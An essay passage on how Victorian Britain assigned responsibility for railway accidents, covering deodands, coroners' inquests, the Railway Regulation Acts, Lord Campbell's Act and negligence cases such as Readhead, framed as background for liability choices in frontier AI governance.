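# How Victorian Britain Assigned Responsibility for Railway Accidents, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

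## How an early railway worked and who could be held to account

Britain's first modern railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in September 1830. Over the next eighty years railways killed and injured many thousands of people. British courts, Parliament and a handful of government inspectors had to decide who should answer for these accidents, and they changed their minds along the way. Any new and fast technology that hurts people raises the same question of who should answer for the harm, and which answer prevents the next accident. Holding someone responsible does not always prevent further accidents. The man easiest to blame for a collision may have no means of preventing another, and a rule that brings money quickly to a widow may leave the signals unchanged.

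The same question now arises with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Private companies developed both technologies faster than lawmakers wrote rules for them. In both, several parties are involved between the design and the injury; with AI, these include the developer that trains a model and the deployer that puts it to use. Governments in 2026 are choosing among much the same tools the Victorians had, and the railway record is long enough to show how some of those choices turned out.

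### A company made by Act of Parliament

A Victorian railway was a private business that nobody could start without Parliament. A line needed an unbroken strip of land, some owners would refuse to sell, and only Parliament could force them. So the promoters of each line asked Parliament for its own Act. Under the *Manchester and Birmingham Railway Act 1837*, for example, the subscribers became "One Body Corporate", which could buy and hold land and could sue and be sued in its own name. An injured passenger could therefore bring a claim against the company itself, without having to pursue its shareholders individually. Thirty years later, the *Railway Companies Act 1867* still defined a railway company as one constituted by an Act, or by a certificate under an Act.

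These private Acts grew longer. The Surrey Iron Railway's Act of 1801 had 95 sections, and the Lancaster and Carlisle's Act of 1844 had 381. Many clauses were the same from one Act to the next, so in 1845 Parliament gathered the usual ones into a general Act. It did the same in the *Railways Clauses Act, 1863* for clauses that had become standard since.

Early lawmakers pictured the railway as something like a toll road. According to Byles (1910), in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*, the first railway Acts provided for a company that supplied only the road, while its users brought their own vehicles. Under that arrangement, many collisions would have led to disputes between independent carriers. But the companies soon found that they had to supply the vehicles and run the trains themselves. From then on, one organisation typically owned the rails, engines and signals, employed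 the driver and the signalman, and wrote the rules they both worked to.

The company divided responsibility among many ranks. In 1889 George Findlay, general manager of the London and North Western Railway, described his company in *The Working and Management of an English Railway*. It had more than 1,800 miles of line, nearly 650 stations and 55,217 staff, under a board of thirty directors drawn from the shareholders. The porter and the signalman answered to the station-master, who answered to a district superintendent, and so on up through the superintendent of the line and the general manager to the chairman and directors. Findlay wrote that when something went wrong, each man in this chain bore his own share of the responsibility. The company gave every servant (the Victorian legal word for an employee) a rule book, which he had to carry on duty so that he could not plead ignorance.

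Spending decisions, by contrast, passed through many people. If a goods agent wanted one extra siding, the proposal went to his district manager, the general manager, another chief officer, the engineer for a plan, the directors for the money, and finally the chairman, who had to be convinced that the cost was "actually unavoidable". Findlay described this process to reassure shareholders, but it also shows that the power to make a line safer lay with the people who approved spending. Although a signalman could break a rule on his own, he needed their approval to get a better signal.

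Findlay was proud of his company, which was already mature when he described it. The railways of the 1830s and 1840s were smaller and more improvised, and their promoters often hired army and navy officers as managers because these men were used to being in command.

### The people who worked the line

An engine driver usually began as a lad cleaning engines. He rose to fireman, feeding the boiler, then drove goods trains, then slow passenger trains and, if he was good enough, expresses. The guard rode in a van, worked a hand brake and was in charge of the train. On Findlay's railway, most passenger guards had been porters, and most goods guards had been goods porters or shunters. Shunters sorted wagons into trains in the yards and spent their days among moving vehicles. Platelayers worked in gangs of three men and a foreman. Each gang inspected about two miles of double line every day and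 kept it in repair, doing much of the work while trains were running.

The signalman's job took longest to appear. The first railways posted "policemen" at stations and junctions to wave a driver to a stop if something was in the way. Since a policeman could not be in two places at once, the companies gave him fixed signals on posts that he could set and leave. By Findlay's time, a signalman went through a specific course of training, an examination by the divisional superintendent and a test for colour-blindness before he had sole charge of any signals.

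Byles, a signal engineer, explains why railways needed this second man. A coach driver could steer round an obstruction, but an engine driver could only stop, and a heavy train at speed cannot stop suddenly. He did not choose his route either, because somebody else set the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. The engine driver therefore could not be wholly responsible for safety, as a coach driver was, and had to share responsibility with someone who could see what he could not.

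This was awkward for the law. After many collisions, a court could question the conduct of at least two servants, and behind them were the officers who had written the rules, set the working hours and decided what equipment to buy.

### Keeping trains apart by the clock

At first, railways relied on the timetable to keep trains apart. Trains were few and slow, and staff cleared the line when one was due, much as inns had cleared their yards for the mail coach. At some junctions every train had to stop before going through. As traffic grew and fast trains began to follow slow ones, a train could catch up with the one ahead, so companies adopted the time-interval system. Most British railways used it from the mid-1830s, according to Rail Engineer's *Railway 200*.

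When a train passed his post, the policeman put his signal to danger and kept it there for a fixed time, typically five minutes. Any train that arrived during that time had to stop. For a further period, which depended on the kind of train that had passed, he either showed a caution signal or stopped the next driver, told him what was ahead and how long ago it had passed, and let him go on. After that he showed the all-right signal, and the next train could pass without slowing.

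The policeman knew when the last train had passed him but not where it was now. Suppose a train passes him at noon, travelling at thirty miles an hour, and breaks down four miles further on at 12.08. The policeman cannot see it, and at 12.10 he gives the all-right signal. A second train passes him at 12.11 at the same speed and will reach the breakdown at 12.19. Preventing a collision now depends on the crew of the first train. If the guard immediately walks back along the line with a flag, at an ordinary pace, he will have covered half a mile when he meets the second engine. If he first spends five minutes helping with the repair, he will have covered about a quarter of a mile, which may not give the second driver enough warning in fog or on a curve.

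A longer interval between trains would have helped, but fewer trains could then have run each day. Byles calls the method cumbersome and "obviously elusive as a positive safeguard", though he grants that it was better than none and cheaper than the block system that followed, which lets only one train into a section of line at a time.

The method also affected who was blamed. A driver could assume the line was clear unless someone signalled otherwise, and a stranded train's own crew had to protect it. After a collision with a stranded train, it was nearly always possible to say that a guard should have gone back sooner or further. But the guard had no say in the separate question of whether trains should run five minutes apart on a guess that the line was clear.

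### Train accidents and accidents to individuals

A train accident happens to a train, such as a collision or derailment. The other kind of accident happens to a person on or near a train that may be running normally, such as a shunter crushed between wagons, a platelayer struck on the track or a passenger who falls while getting out too early. The division depends on the event and not on who the victim was, so a collision that kills a driver is a train accident, while an accident in which a passenger is run over crossing the line belongs to the other kind.

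Collisions filled the newspapers, but other kinds of accident did most of the harm. The National Archives' *Accident register for the North Eastern Railway Company* summarises that company's own accident book for 1860 to 1865. The book lists 629 casualties, of whom 194 died. The casualties included 329 railway staff, 190 passengers, and 110 trespassers or pedestrians. In the same period there were fourteen crashes and collisions and nine derailments. Even if each of those 23 events had hurt ten people, most of the casualties would still have come from other accidents.

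In 1900 around seven railway workers were hurt or killed for every passenger hurt, according to the Railway Work, Life & Death project's *Tom Rolt's Red for Danger*, compared with fewer than two in the earlier North Eastern register. Passengers may have become safer in between, or companies may have recorded injuries to their own workers more thoroughly. One register from one company isn't enough to settle this.

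Accidents to workers killed more people than crashes did, but they drew less notice because workers died in ones and twos, out of sight, in ways that looked ordinary. Crashes, the Railway Work, Life & Death project points out, were big, rare and often public, and their victims came from every class. Inspectors got formal powers to investigate train accidents in 1871 but accidents to railway staff only in 1900, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a history by the Office of Rail and Road, today's regulator. In 1874, between those dates, 788 railway workers died.

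### Compensating, punishing and finding causes

An injured passenger or worker who wanted damages normally had to prove negligence, meaning that someone had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had caused the injury. Showing that a crash had broken his leg was not enough. Much of the evidence was held by the company, in its records and in the memories of its employees. If nobody had been careless, as when a rail broke from a flaw that no inspection could have found, he generally got nothing.

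A judgment against a careless signalman on weekly wages was worth little. Vicarious liability solved that problem by making an employer liable to outsiders for wrongs that its servants committed in the course of their work, even if the employer itself had done nothing wrong. A passenger had to show only that the signalman had been careless while on duty, not that the directors had been careless. The rule protected outsiders, but judges treated the company's own workers much less kindly.

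Under no-fault compensation, a claimant has to prove the injury but not that anyone was careless. The London and North Western had a scheme like this from 1871, an insurance society that its wages staff outside the locomotive department had to join. Men paid between a penny and threepence a week, the company added five-sixths of that amount, and the society paid up to £100 for a death on duty. Findlay praised it because the money came without delay and without any question about the circumstances. In exchange, the men gave up their right to claim under an Act of 1880. Findlay, himself a manager, thought this an excellent bargain for them.

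If an injured man is paid without anyone asking how he was hurt, nobody learns from the accident unless the bill is large enough to make the payer investigate. In 1888 Findlay's society had 39,602 members and paid out £29,148, about fifteen shillings per member, and the company contributed less than half of the premiums. That probably put little pressure on the directors.

Punishment was a matter for the criminal law. A railway servant whose neglect killed someone could be tried for manslaughter, often after a coroner's inquest, which was the first public hearing after most fatal accidents. The coroner was a local official who investigated violent or sudden deaths with a jury of local men, who heard witnesses and decided how the person had died. The jurors could also name someone as criminally to blame, which could send him to trial, but they could not award damages. Inquests were held only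 for deaths, so an accident that caused only injuries, however severe, did not lead to one.

Finding the causes of an accident is different from deciding who should pay compensation or be prosecuted. Suppose a signalman near the end of a long shift forgets that a train is standing on the line and lets another run into it. A passenger's lawyer only needs to show that he was careless and at work, and once the company has paid, the inquiry can stop. A prosecutor needs to know whether he was careless enough for it to be a crime. Someone trying to prevent the next collision also needs to know how many hours he had been on duty, how many trains he was handling, and why nothing in the signal box had stopped him.

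Each inquiry can also interfere with the others. A signalman who may go to prison has a strong reason to withhold what an investigator needs to hear, and officers who expect damages claims will be slow to admit that their equipment was out of date. Companies did look for causes in private. Findlay describes a monthly conference of officers that reviewed mishaps and discussed how to prevent similar ones, but its recommendations had no force until the directors approved them.

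### Company, servant and state

Responsibility for an accident could fall on the company, its employees or the state, which let lines open and could have demanded more of them than it did. Lawsuits, statutes and inspection were the three means of assigning it. A lawsuit came after the harm, and only if the victim or his family had the money, evidence and legal right to bring one. Parliament could pass statutes that set requirements for companies in advance or changed who was entitled to sue. The Board of Trade, the government department that supervised railways for most of the period from 1840 to 1919, carried out inspections. Its inspecting officers, mostly Royal Engineers, examined new lines before they opened and investigated accidents. From 1842 they could postpone an opening on safety grounds, as ORR records, but after an accident they could for the most part only make recommendations.

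The means of holding people to account did not affect everyone equally. People sued companies because companies had money. Nobody could sue the Crown for negligence in this period, and a government that had allowed a dangerous practice to continue risked little more than hard questions in Parliament. Railway employees rarely had enough money to be worth suing, but they could be dismissed, fined or imprisoned.

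## Coroners, deodands and the first Railway Acts, 1830 to 1846

William Huskisson, a Liverpool MP and former President of the Board of Trade, died on 15 September 1830, the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. His train had stopped for water, and he had got off and walked along the line to greet the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister. The locomotive *Rocket*, approaching on the other track, ran over his leg. An inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death, and no further inquiry followed. Parliament had passed no general law on railway safety, and no official had the job of investigating why passengers could walk on a line in use. Huskisson's widow could not have sued the company, however careless its employees had been, because English law gave a family no claim for a death.

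### What a death cost the company

In a stage-coach case of 1808, Lord Ellenborough held that a husband could recover nothing for the death of his wife. Lord Campbell, a former Attorney General, explained the reasoning behind this rule to the House of Lords in April 1846, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Some lawyers held that a life was too valuable to price, and that a killing through gross carelessness was a felony, so the family's civil claim merged into the crime and was lost. Lord Brougham, who agreed with Campbell that the law was bad, mocked the argument about value by saying that because the courts could not award an infinite sum, they awarded nothing.

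So a railway company had to compensate a passenger who lost a leg through its servants' negligence, but owed his family nothing if he died. According to Hansard, an MP complained in the Commons in July 1846 that if a man died during his lawsuit, the case stopped and his family had to pay the costs.

The only penalty a company itself could face for a death was the deodand. This was the object that had caused the death, or a sum of money in its place, which a coroner's jury declared forfeit to the Crown. Campbell explained the old rules to the Lords in February 1845, in a speech recorded in Hansard. They applied whether or not the owner was at fault. If a man fell to his death from a moving waggon, the Crown could take the waggon, the horses and the load, but if the waggon was standing still it took only the wheel he had been climbing. On that reasoning a jury could treat a whole moving train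 as forfeit. The money had once paid for masses for the dead person's soul. By the 1840s the Crown had granted the right to collect it in many places to local lords and town corporations, and the dead person's family received none of it.

Juries had turned the deodand into a penalty for carelessness. They set the sum to match the owner's fault and found no deodand if they thought him blameless. After Sir George Cayley's steam-carriage ran into a London shop and its driver died of his injuries, The Spectator reported a deodand of £10, which the jury set to show its disapproval of such machines on common roads. Railway juries set larger sums. In 1840, The Spectator reported that a juror at an inquest after an accident on the Eastern Counties line complained he had heard the company did not mean to pay "a shilling of the deodand". He thought the stretch of line had been unfit to open.

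He was probably right to doubt that the company would pay. The law of deodands covered accidental deaths, and did not apply where culpable negligence had made the death manslaughter. If a jury recorded gross carelessness in its written finding, the Court of Queen's Bench could quash the deodand on the ground that the jury should have accused somebody of a crime. Campbell told the Lords that for ten years the court had almost always thrown out such findings.

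Thomas Wakley, a surgeon who was both coroner for Middlesex and an MP, had tried to secure a deodand that would survive legal challenge. One of his juries had set a deodand of £2,000 on the London and Birmingham Railway because the company had kept on a man with a record of gross offences, whose carelessness then contributed to an accident. According to Hansard's report of the July 1846 debate, Wakley said he had sent the finding to his solicitors, a barrister, the Attorney General and finally Serjeant Stephen, a leading advocate, who kept it for forty-eight hours and changed nothing. The Queen's Bench still set it aside. Campbell liked to quote Wakley's opinion that deodands did no good, but Wakley blamed this on the judges, who would not let them stand.

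### Sonning Cutting, 1841

At about half past four on the morning of 24 December 1841, a Great Western luggage train left Paddington for Bristol. It carried about 37 passengers, most of them stonemasons going home for Christmas, some with their wives. The company had put them in open trucks between the engine's tender and a long line of heavily loaded goods wagons. Just before seven, the train ran into earth that had slid across the rails in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The engine left the track and stopped almost at once, and the wagons behind crushed the passengers against it. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth died in hospital six days later. The Spectator reported the next day that the engine's crew had escaped unhurt.

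The main inquest hearing took place four days after the accident, in an inn near the cutting. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, attended with its chairman. The coroner asked the jury to consider whether the slip had come without warning or after signs that the company ought to have acted on. A labourer and a bricklayer who often crossed the cutting had seen earth slipping there about two weeks earlier. One of the company's men said that he and four others had drained that slip, and that the company had posted a night watch only until they finished the repair. Brunel answered that the fatal slip was a new one close to the old. He also defended the position of the passenger trucks, saying that passengers at the back of the train would have been in danger from any train that ran into it from behind.

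The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. The coroner would not disclose the jury's reasons, but it later emerged that the jurors blamed the company for placing passengers so near the engine and for failing to keep a sufficient watch. A second jury, at the inquest into the death of the man who died in hospital, set a further deodand of £100 and recommended moving passenger trucks further from the engine.

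These were sensible questions about decisions that only managers could have made. A manslaughter charge would have needed an individual to accuse, whereas a deodand let the jurors penalise the company. Brunel's answer also had some merit, since the railways then separated trains by time intervals, and trains did run into the backs of others. Neither jury could settle the engineering question, and the company did not have to follow either jury's advice.

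The deodands were never paid, because a Board of Trade inspector cleared the company of blame and the courts overturned both on technical grounds. The £1,100 would have gone to Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor and a local MP, who had sat through the inquest. Newspapers suggested that he would share it among the injured and bereaved, but he denied this. He did not expect the company ever to pay and thought it unkind to raise people's hopes. Two months after the accident, William Ewart asked in the Commons whether the government meant to do anything for families who could get no compensation, and whether it would alter the law of deodand. The Attorney General replied that he knew of no such intention.

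### The Acts of 1840 and 1842

Parliament had by then begun to regulate railways without changing the law on deaths. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, passed on 10 August, gave the Board of Trade its first general powers over the companies. A company had to give the Board a month's notice before opening a line, and faced a penalty of £20 for each day it ran trains without having done so. The Board could demand returns of traffic, charges and all accidents that had caused personal injury, and it was a crime for an officer to wilfully falsify a return. The Board could also appoint inspectors, who had the right to enter any railway and examine its works, stations, engines and carriages. To keep inspectors independent, the Act barred anyone who had been a director or paid officer of a railway company within the past year from the role. The Board could also direct prosecutions to enforce the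 companies' own Acts of Parliament.

An inspector could report that a new line was dangerous, but the company could still open it once the month was up. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* changed this for passenger lines. If the inspector reported that opening would endanger the public, because the works or track were incomplete or the arrangements for working the line were insufficient, the Board could order a postponement of up to a month. It could repeat the order as often as the inspector repeated his objection. The company was entitled to a copy of his report and faced a penalty of £20 a day if it opened despite the order.

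Companies also had forty-eight hours to report to the Board any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The Board could call for returns of other serious accidents, including those in which nobody was hurt, and no court could admit these returns as evidence. That gave companies less reason to hide near misses. It also meant an injured passenger could not use a company's returns against it in court.

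Some sections, passed seven months after Sonning, dealt with earthworks. A company could enter neighbouring land to repair or prevent a slip, and in an emergency it could do so without asking the Board first. If the Board certified that safety required it, the company could buy extra land to make its slopes gentler. These sections removed a legal obstacle for companies that wanted to improve their lines, but left the decision to them.

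Parliament gave the Board little power over a line once it had opened. The Board could not order a company to put up signals, employ more signalmen, keep a watch on a cutting or move its passengers away from the engine. But the 1842 Act required gates at level crossings to stay shut across the road unless the Board ordered otherwise, and the Board could settle safety disputes between companies that shared a junction or terminus if one of them asked. Neither Act gave inspectors an express power to investigate accidents, so they relied on their general right to enter and examine, and on the companies' cooperation. Magistrates could imprison railway servants for misconduct. Companies had to report injuries to "the Public" within forty-eight hours, but they did not have to report the death of a platelayer hit by a train.

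### The first inspections and the first returns

The inspectors' work on accidents began almost at once. On 7 August 1840, three days before the first Act became law, a passenger train on the Hull and Selby Railway was nearing Howden in Yorkshire with an iron casting on the wagon behind the tender. The casting, part of a weighing machine for Hull station, weighed about two and a half tons and was longer than the wagon. It fell onto the rails and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five passengers.

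Sir Frederick Smith, an officer of the Royal Engineers and the first Inspector-General of Railways, questioned the train crew and the men who had loaded the casting. They either swore that somebody had lashed it down or said they could not remember. A civil engineer who had ridden in the same carriage as the victims thought nobody had lashed it at all. Smith did not try to settle who was telling the truth. Any ropes had chafed through, so the men responsible at Selby had failed to secure the load either way. He recommended that companies fit wagons with frames to hold large objects, and that the goods foreman inspect the wagons himself and certify in writing that he had done so. Unlike a deodand, his recommendations showed other companies how to avoid the same accident, but they were only advice.

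In February 1842 the Board's Railway Department reported on 1841, the first full calendar year of returns. It sorted accidents partly by whether the victim was to blame. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reproduces the figures.

| Class of accident in 1841 | Accidents | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or danger to the public from causes beyond passengers' control | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Injury to individuals through their own negligence or misconduct | 36 | 17 | 20 |
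| Injury to servants, with no danger to the public | 60 | 28 | 36 |

The Sonning accident must account for about a third of the deaths in the top row. The middle row counts 17 people judged to have died through their own fault, based on information from the companies that the dead could not dispute. A man who jumped from a moving train would be counted there whether or not the guard had told him it was going to stop. The bottom row has the most deaths, even though the Department admitted that it was incomplete. The Board had not asked companies for returns of accidents "not of a public nature".

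The Department was pleased with the trend. It counted 28 public accidents in the last five months of 1840 and only 29 in the whole of 1841. Collisions in which one train overtook another, the danger Brunel had described at Sonning, fell from 17 in the eight months to April 1841 to five in the following nine. The Department credited much of this to precautions the Inspector-General had suggested, such as fixed signals at stations, better tail-lamps and proper timetables for goods trains. It also credited better engine-drivers and the example set by prosecuting bad ones.

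The fall in collisions is too large to attribute easily to chance, but its cause is uncertain. The companies were gaining experience at the same time, and the Department was judging its own advice on less than two years of figures. Still, the companies seem to have adopted much of what the inspectors suggested without being legally required to, and later governments took this as a reason not to compel them.

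Inspectors also took a risk when they approved new lines. In June 1846 Smith's successor, Major-General Charles Pasley, passed the North British Railway's line from Edinburgh to Berwick. Heavy rain in September damaged its bridges and earthworks and put nineteen miles of track out of use. Pasley then approved temporary repairs by word of mouth, and some of those also failed. Critics attacked him, and the government abolished his post when it reorganised the inspectorate in November.

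### The bargain of 1846

In 1845 Campbell introduced a bill to abolish deodands, while Lord Lyttelton introduced one to let families sue. Campbell thought the law of deodands absurd, but he refused to abolish it on its own. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that fear of a deodand might at least make coach proprietors and railway directors more careful, and that public safety required something in its place. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, whose court had quashed many deodands, agreed. In May 1846, Hansard records, he said that abolishing deodands was a strong argument for the other bill because they were the only security against reckless killing. Campbell added that if a railway company broke the Lord Chancellor's leg it would be extremely sorry, because he could sue, but it would "not care one farthing" if it killed him.

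Pairing the bills also had a political use. The Commons had let both drop in 1845, and Campbell, who had charge of both by 1846, had heard that a single railway company could muster eighty votes there. Abolishing deodands gave the companies something in return for a new liability, and seems to have softened their opposition.

The Commons also worried about colliery owners. One member said that an explosion might kill ninety men, usually through the neglect of one badly paid worker, and leave the owners facing eighty or ninety lawsuits. Another pointed out that if the same crash killed an artisan and a man with £10,000 a year, a jury would award their families very different sums. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief law officer, replied to the first member that the bill created no new ground of liability. It only let a family sue where the victim could have sued if he had lived, much as Scottish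 families already did.

Both bills became law that August. Under the Fatal Accidents Act, often called Lord Campbell's Act, the dead person's executor or administrator could sue for the benefit of the husband or wife, parents and children. The jury set damages in proportion to the family's loss and, under a Commons amendment, divided them among the relatives. The claim could go ahead even if the death amounted to a felony, which had previously been an obstacle. The Act took effect on 26 August, and deodands ended on 1 September. According to Hansard, Campbell predicted that juries would now award enough to teach a lesson to companies that economised on equipment or competent staff.

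Bereaved families gained most, provided they could prove negligence and afford a lawsuit. Companies could now be sued over deaths, but in exchange they no longer faced deodands, which judges had seldom let anyone collect. Lords of manors lost the occasional income from deodands, and Parliament did not compensate them.

From September 1846, coroners' juries could still criticise a company, as the Sonning jurors had, but they could no longer make it pay. Campbell thought jurors were too inflamed to judge fairly so soon after a death and without a proper defence. Elisabeth Cawthon's *Job Accidents and the Law in England's Early Railway Age* traces the harshness of judges and legislators towards injured workers partly to their anger at coroners like Wakley.

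Railway servants' families gained much less than passengers' families. A family could sue only if the dead man could have sued, and since 1837 judges had been making it very hard for a worker to sue his own employer.

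## What companies owed passengers and neighbours, 1844 to 1875

A passenger had a far better chance in court than a railway servant. He still had to prove negligence, but from the 1840s judges let juries infer it from the crash itself. A farmer whose hay caught fire as a train passed had much the same advantage at first, but later lost it.

### Proving that a crash was the company's fault

The leading case began on 2 October 1841, when a Brighton train with two engines left the rails in Copyhold Cutting, near Haywards Heath, on a line that had opened in July. *Copyhold Cutting Train Crash*, adapted from a Board of Trade report, records 97 passengers and four deaths: both firemen and two servants of a Dr Carpue. Carpue, a surgeon of about seventy-two, ended up lying between two wheels.

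He sued the company. It owed him a duty of care because it had accepted him as a passenger, and nobody disputed that. He had to prove that its servants had broken the duty, that this had caused his injuries, and how much he had lost. The breach was the hardest to prove. As the Sussex Advertiser reported in December 1842, the company's men had repaired the track by the evening of the accident. Professor Peter Barlow, whom the government sent to inspect it, came days later and found a rail that a wheel had cut into, and drains running with sand and mud. The company's guards, drivers and engineers swore that the train had been doing about 25 miles an hour on a sound track. Its counsel pointed out that a government inspector had approved the line, and argued that accidents would happen even on the best-run railway.

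Some of the company's own evidence hurt its case. For three or four days, the man in charge of the cutting had been signalling trains to slow down because of heavy rain. The driver of the leading engine saw the signal but did not slow further because he thought he had already slowed enough. By his own account, he was twenty-one and had been a driver for little more than a month. The jury awarded Carpue £250.

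The case was reported in 1844 because of what the judge, Lord Denman, told the jury. He said that since the company alone managed both the line and the engines, the jurors could presume that its lack of care caused the accident unless it gave another explanation. Carpue could not be expected to explain the derailment because he had no way of knowing its cause.

Later courts built on this. In *Skinner v London, Brighton and South Coast Railway* they treated a collision between two trains as prima facie evidence of negligence, meaning enough to win if the company had no answer to it. The general rule came in 1865, in a case about a customs officer knocked down outside a warehouse by six falling bags of sugar. According to Trans-Lex's report of *Scott v The London and St. Katherine Docks Company*, the judges held that a jury could infer negligence if the defendant had been managing the thing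 that did the damage and the accident was of a kind that does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care. Counsel for the injured man had asked what more his client could have proved without calling the dock company's employees as witnesses.

Courts treated accidents at stations differently, because people trip and fall in well-kept buildings too. The American lawyer Seymour Thompson collected the English decisions in *The Law of Carriers of Passengers* (1880). One man who could not read went looking for a lavatory at night, opened the door of the lamp-room and fell down the steps inside. Another slipped on a staircase whose brass edging had worn smooth. A third was looking at a timetable when a plank and a roll of zinc fell through the station roof, but he could not show that the man working on the roof was the company's servant. All three lost their cases. But a passenger whose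 train set him down in the dark on the wrong side of the line, and who fell over some luggage while walking round the train, had a case that could go to a jury.

The law on train doors was somewhere in between. In 1870 The Spectator's *Compensation for Railway Accidents* complained that a passenger who fell out when a door fastening gave way still needed positive proof of negligence. Within a few years the courts had decided that a door swinging open on a moving train was prima facie evidence that nobody had checked it at the last station. A Scottish judge later treated the point as settled, in a judgment available on BAILII, a free archive of case law.

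### Journeys over another company's line

By the 1860s one ticket could take a passenger over the lines of several companies. In *Great Western Railway v Blake* (1862), the Great Western had sold a ticket for a journey that ended on the South Wales Railway. The Great Western's train ran into an engine that South Wales staff had carelessly left on the line. The Great Western's own staff had done nothing wrong, and it argued that the passenger should sue the other company.

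The judges held the Great Western liable because it had sold a single journey, and so had undertaken that somebody would take reasonable care throughout, whoever owned the rails. The passenger had no part in the companies' agreements and could hardly be expected to know where one company's staff took over from another's. The companies knew this and could settle between themselves which of them would bear the loss.

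This mattered more because suing the other company could be risky. Under a doctrine that began with an omnibus accident in 1849, the law treated a driver's carelessness as his passenger's own. If two companies' trains collided through the fault of both crews, a passenger who sued the other company could lose because his own driver had been careless. He was usually safer suing the company whose train he had been on. A court applied the doctrine to a railway collision in 1875, in *Armstrong v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway*.

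### The flaw that nobody could find

*Readhead v Midland Railway* showed the limit of what the courts would require of companies. Readhead was travelling from Nottingham to South Shields when the metal tyre of a wheel broke and his carriage overturned. The weld contained an air bubble that the manufacturer could not have prevented and no inspection could have found. Nobody had been careless, so Readhead argued that a company selling a ticket guaranteed that its carriage was fit for the journey.

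Carriers of goods did give something close to that guarantee. They were liable as insurers for almost any loss or damage, even if they had taken every care. The rule was centuries old, and the usual justification was that a carrier had sole charge of the goods and might otherwise collude with thieves. Passengers were not in the carrier's custody in the same way, and they could give evidence of what had happened to them.

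Readhead lost in the Queen's Bench, where Lush, Mellor and Blackburn heard the case on 15 May 1867, according to ICLR's *Readhead v. The Midland Railway Company*. Blackburn dissented. In 1869 the appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision. In the judgment quoted in Alexi's *The duty of railways to passengers*, they defined the contract as one to take care, including the use of skill and foresight, but not as a warranty against defects that "no skill, care or foresight could have detected".

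Much of their reasoning was about fairness. If every ticket carried an implied guarantee, the company would have made a promise it had no means of keeping. The stage-coach precedents conflicted. In 1809 a judge had said that a coach owner was not liable if the axle was sound as far as the eye could see. A later court held another owner liable for a hidden defect in an axle, though close inspection might have revealed it. In 1845 a Massachusetts court decided for the owner of a coach whose axle had a flaw three-eighths of an inch long inside sound iron.

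New York's highest court had taken the opposite view in 1862, in a case about a cracked railway axle. The court admitted that strict liability might seem hard on the company, but thought a plain rule would probably cost carriers no more than arguing over the standard of care before juries. The rule also meant that injured passengers did not pay for defects in the company's equipment. English judges gave more weight to whether it was fair to blame the company than to which side could better afford the loss.

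### What a life was worth

Since 1846 the families of people who died had also been able to sue, but only for the money they had lost. In 1852, in a different *Blake* case, against the Midland Railway, the Queen's Bench ruled that a jury could award nothing for a widow's grief. The 1846 Act also limited which relatives could claim. *Rather Interested in Railways* (28 September 1861), an article in Charles Dickens's magazine All the Year Round, noted that the Act counted grandparents, grandchildren and step-relations as parents and children, but went no further. A niece who had depended entirely on her uncle got nothing, however reckless the company had been. Brothers and sisters could not claim either.

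An MP had pointed out in 1846 that a rich man's death would cost a company far more than an artisan's. In April 1860 a rail broke under a Great Northern train at Hatfield, and the accident killed a Hertfordshire landowner named Pym. The rail was old and cracked at both ends, and the company had turned it over to run trains on the unworn side. Pym, who had an income of nearly £4,000 a year, left a widow and nine children but no will. The eldest son inherited most of the property, and his eight brothers and sisters received only £100 a year each while their mother lived.

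The jury awarded £1,000 to the widow, nothing to the eldest son and £1,500 to each of the other children, for a total of £13,000. It reasoned that Pym would have provided for the younger children if he had lived. Higher courts later accepted that a family could claim for a loss of this kind.

The award alarmed the companies, and in June 1861 the Spectator took their side. It argued that a railway had to carry everybody at the same fare, and that a booking clerk could not tell which passengers were rich. A railway could charge more for carrying muslin than salt, but had no way of charging more for a millionaire. The Spectator also argued that the law of inheritance had kept Pym's land from his younger children, and would have done the same if he had died of cholera. It suggested a legal maximum of perhaps one year's income, and pointed out that shipowners' liability was already limited to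 the value of the ship.

It also doubted that big awards made anyone more careful. The money came from shareholders, who had nothing to do with the accident, while the engineer responsible for the rail paid nothing and the directors lost only a little on their own shares. It thought big awards would mainly make companies fight just claims harder.

### The companies' complaint and the reply

In the summer of 1861 the chairmen of the main companies agreed to call a conference of every railway in the kingdom to take the question of damages to Parliament. Within weeks, two terrible collisions occurred, in the Clayton tunnel on the Brighton line and at Kentish Town. The magazine All the Year Round suggested holding the conference in the tunnel and claimed that the companies wanted to kill wealthy passengers "at a great reduction of charge".

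Despite its sarcasm, the magazine was arguing that large awards could help prevent accidents. The companies did not much mind paying the small sums due to a mechanic's widow, but they did mind paying for Pym, and the fear of another such award might make a board spend money on the line. Since rich and poor rode in the same trains, labourers gained from precautions that companies took to protect landowners in first class. The magazine reckoned that the Great Northern had lost £13,000 by trying to save about thirteen shillings on a rail.

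The companies also protested that most accidents were the fault of individual servants who had broken company rules. The magazine answered that a company could not clear itself by blaming a signalman when it had chosen his hours and the timetable. The signalman at Kentish Town, a youth of nineteen on fourteen shillings a week, had worked fifteen and a half hours one day and ten the next, without proper supervision. On the Brighton line, staff had sent three trains out of the terminus in quick succession, all of them late or early.

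The two articles disagreed most sharply about whether a loss to shareholders would change how managers behaved. As the Spectator pointed out, directors did not pay the damages themselves, but they answered to shareholders who watched the dividend, and £13,000 was enough to reduce it noticeably. Neither article had figures on accidents before and after large awards, though the statistician William Farr later claimed that damages had made the railways safer.

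Crashes with many victims cost much more. After a collision at New Cross, the London and Brighton company had to pay about £50,000 on roughly eighty claims, an average of some £625 each. The company's defenders pointed out that the passengers had paid no more than £16 in fares between them. The Spectator, whose position had changed greatly since 1861, replied in 1870 that the company had run excursion trains on an overcrowded line with overworked drivers and signalmen, and that nothing would deter it from doing so again if liability were based on fares.

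### Lawyers, doctors and railway spine

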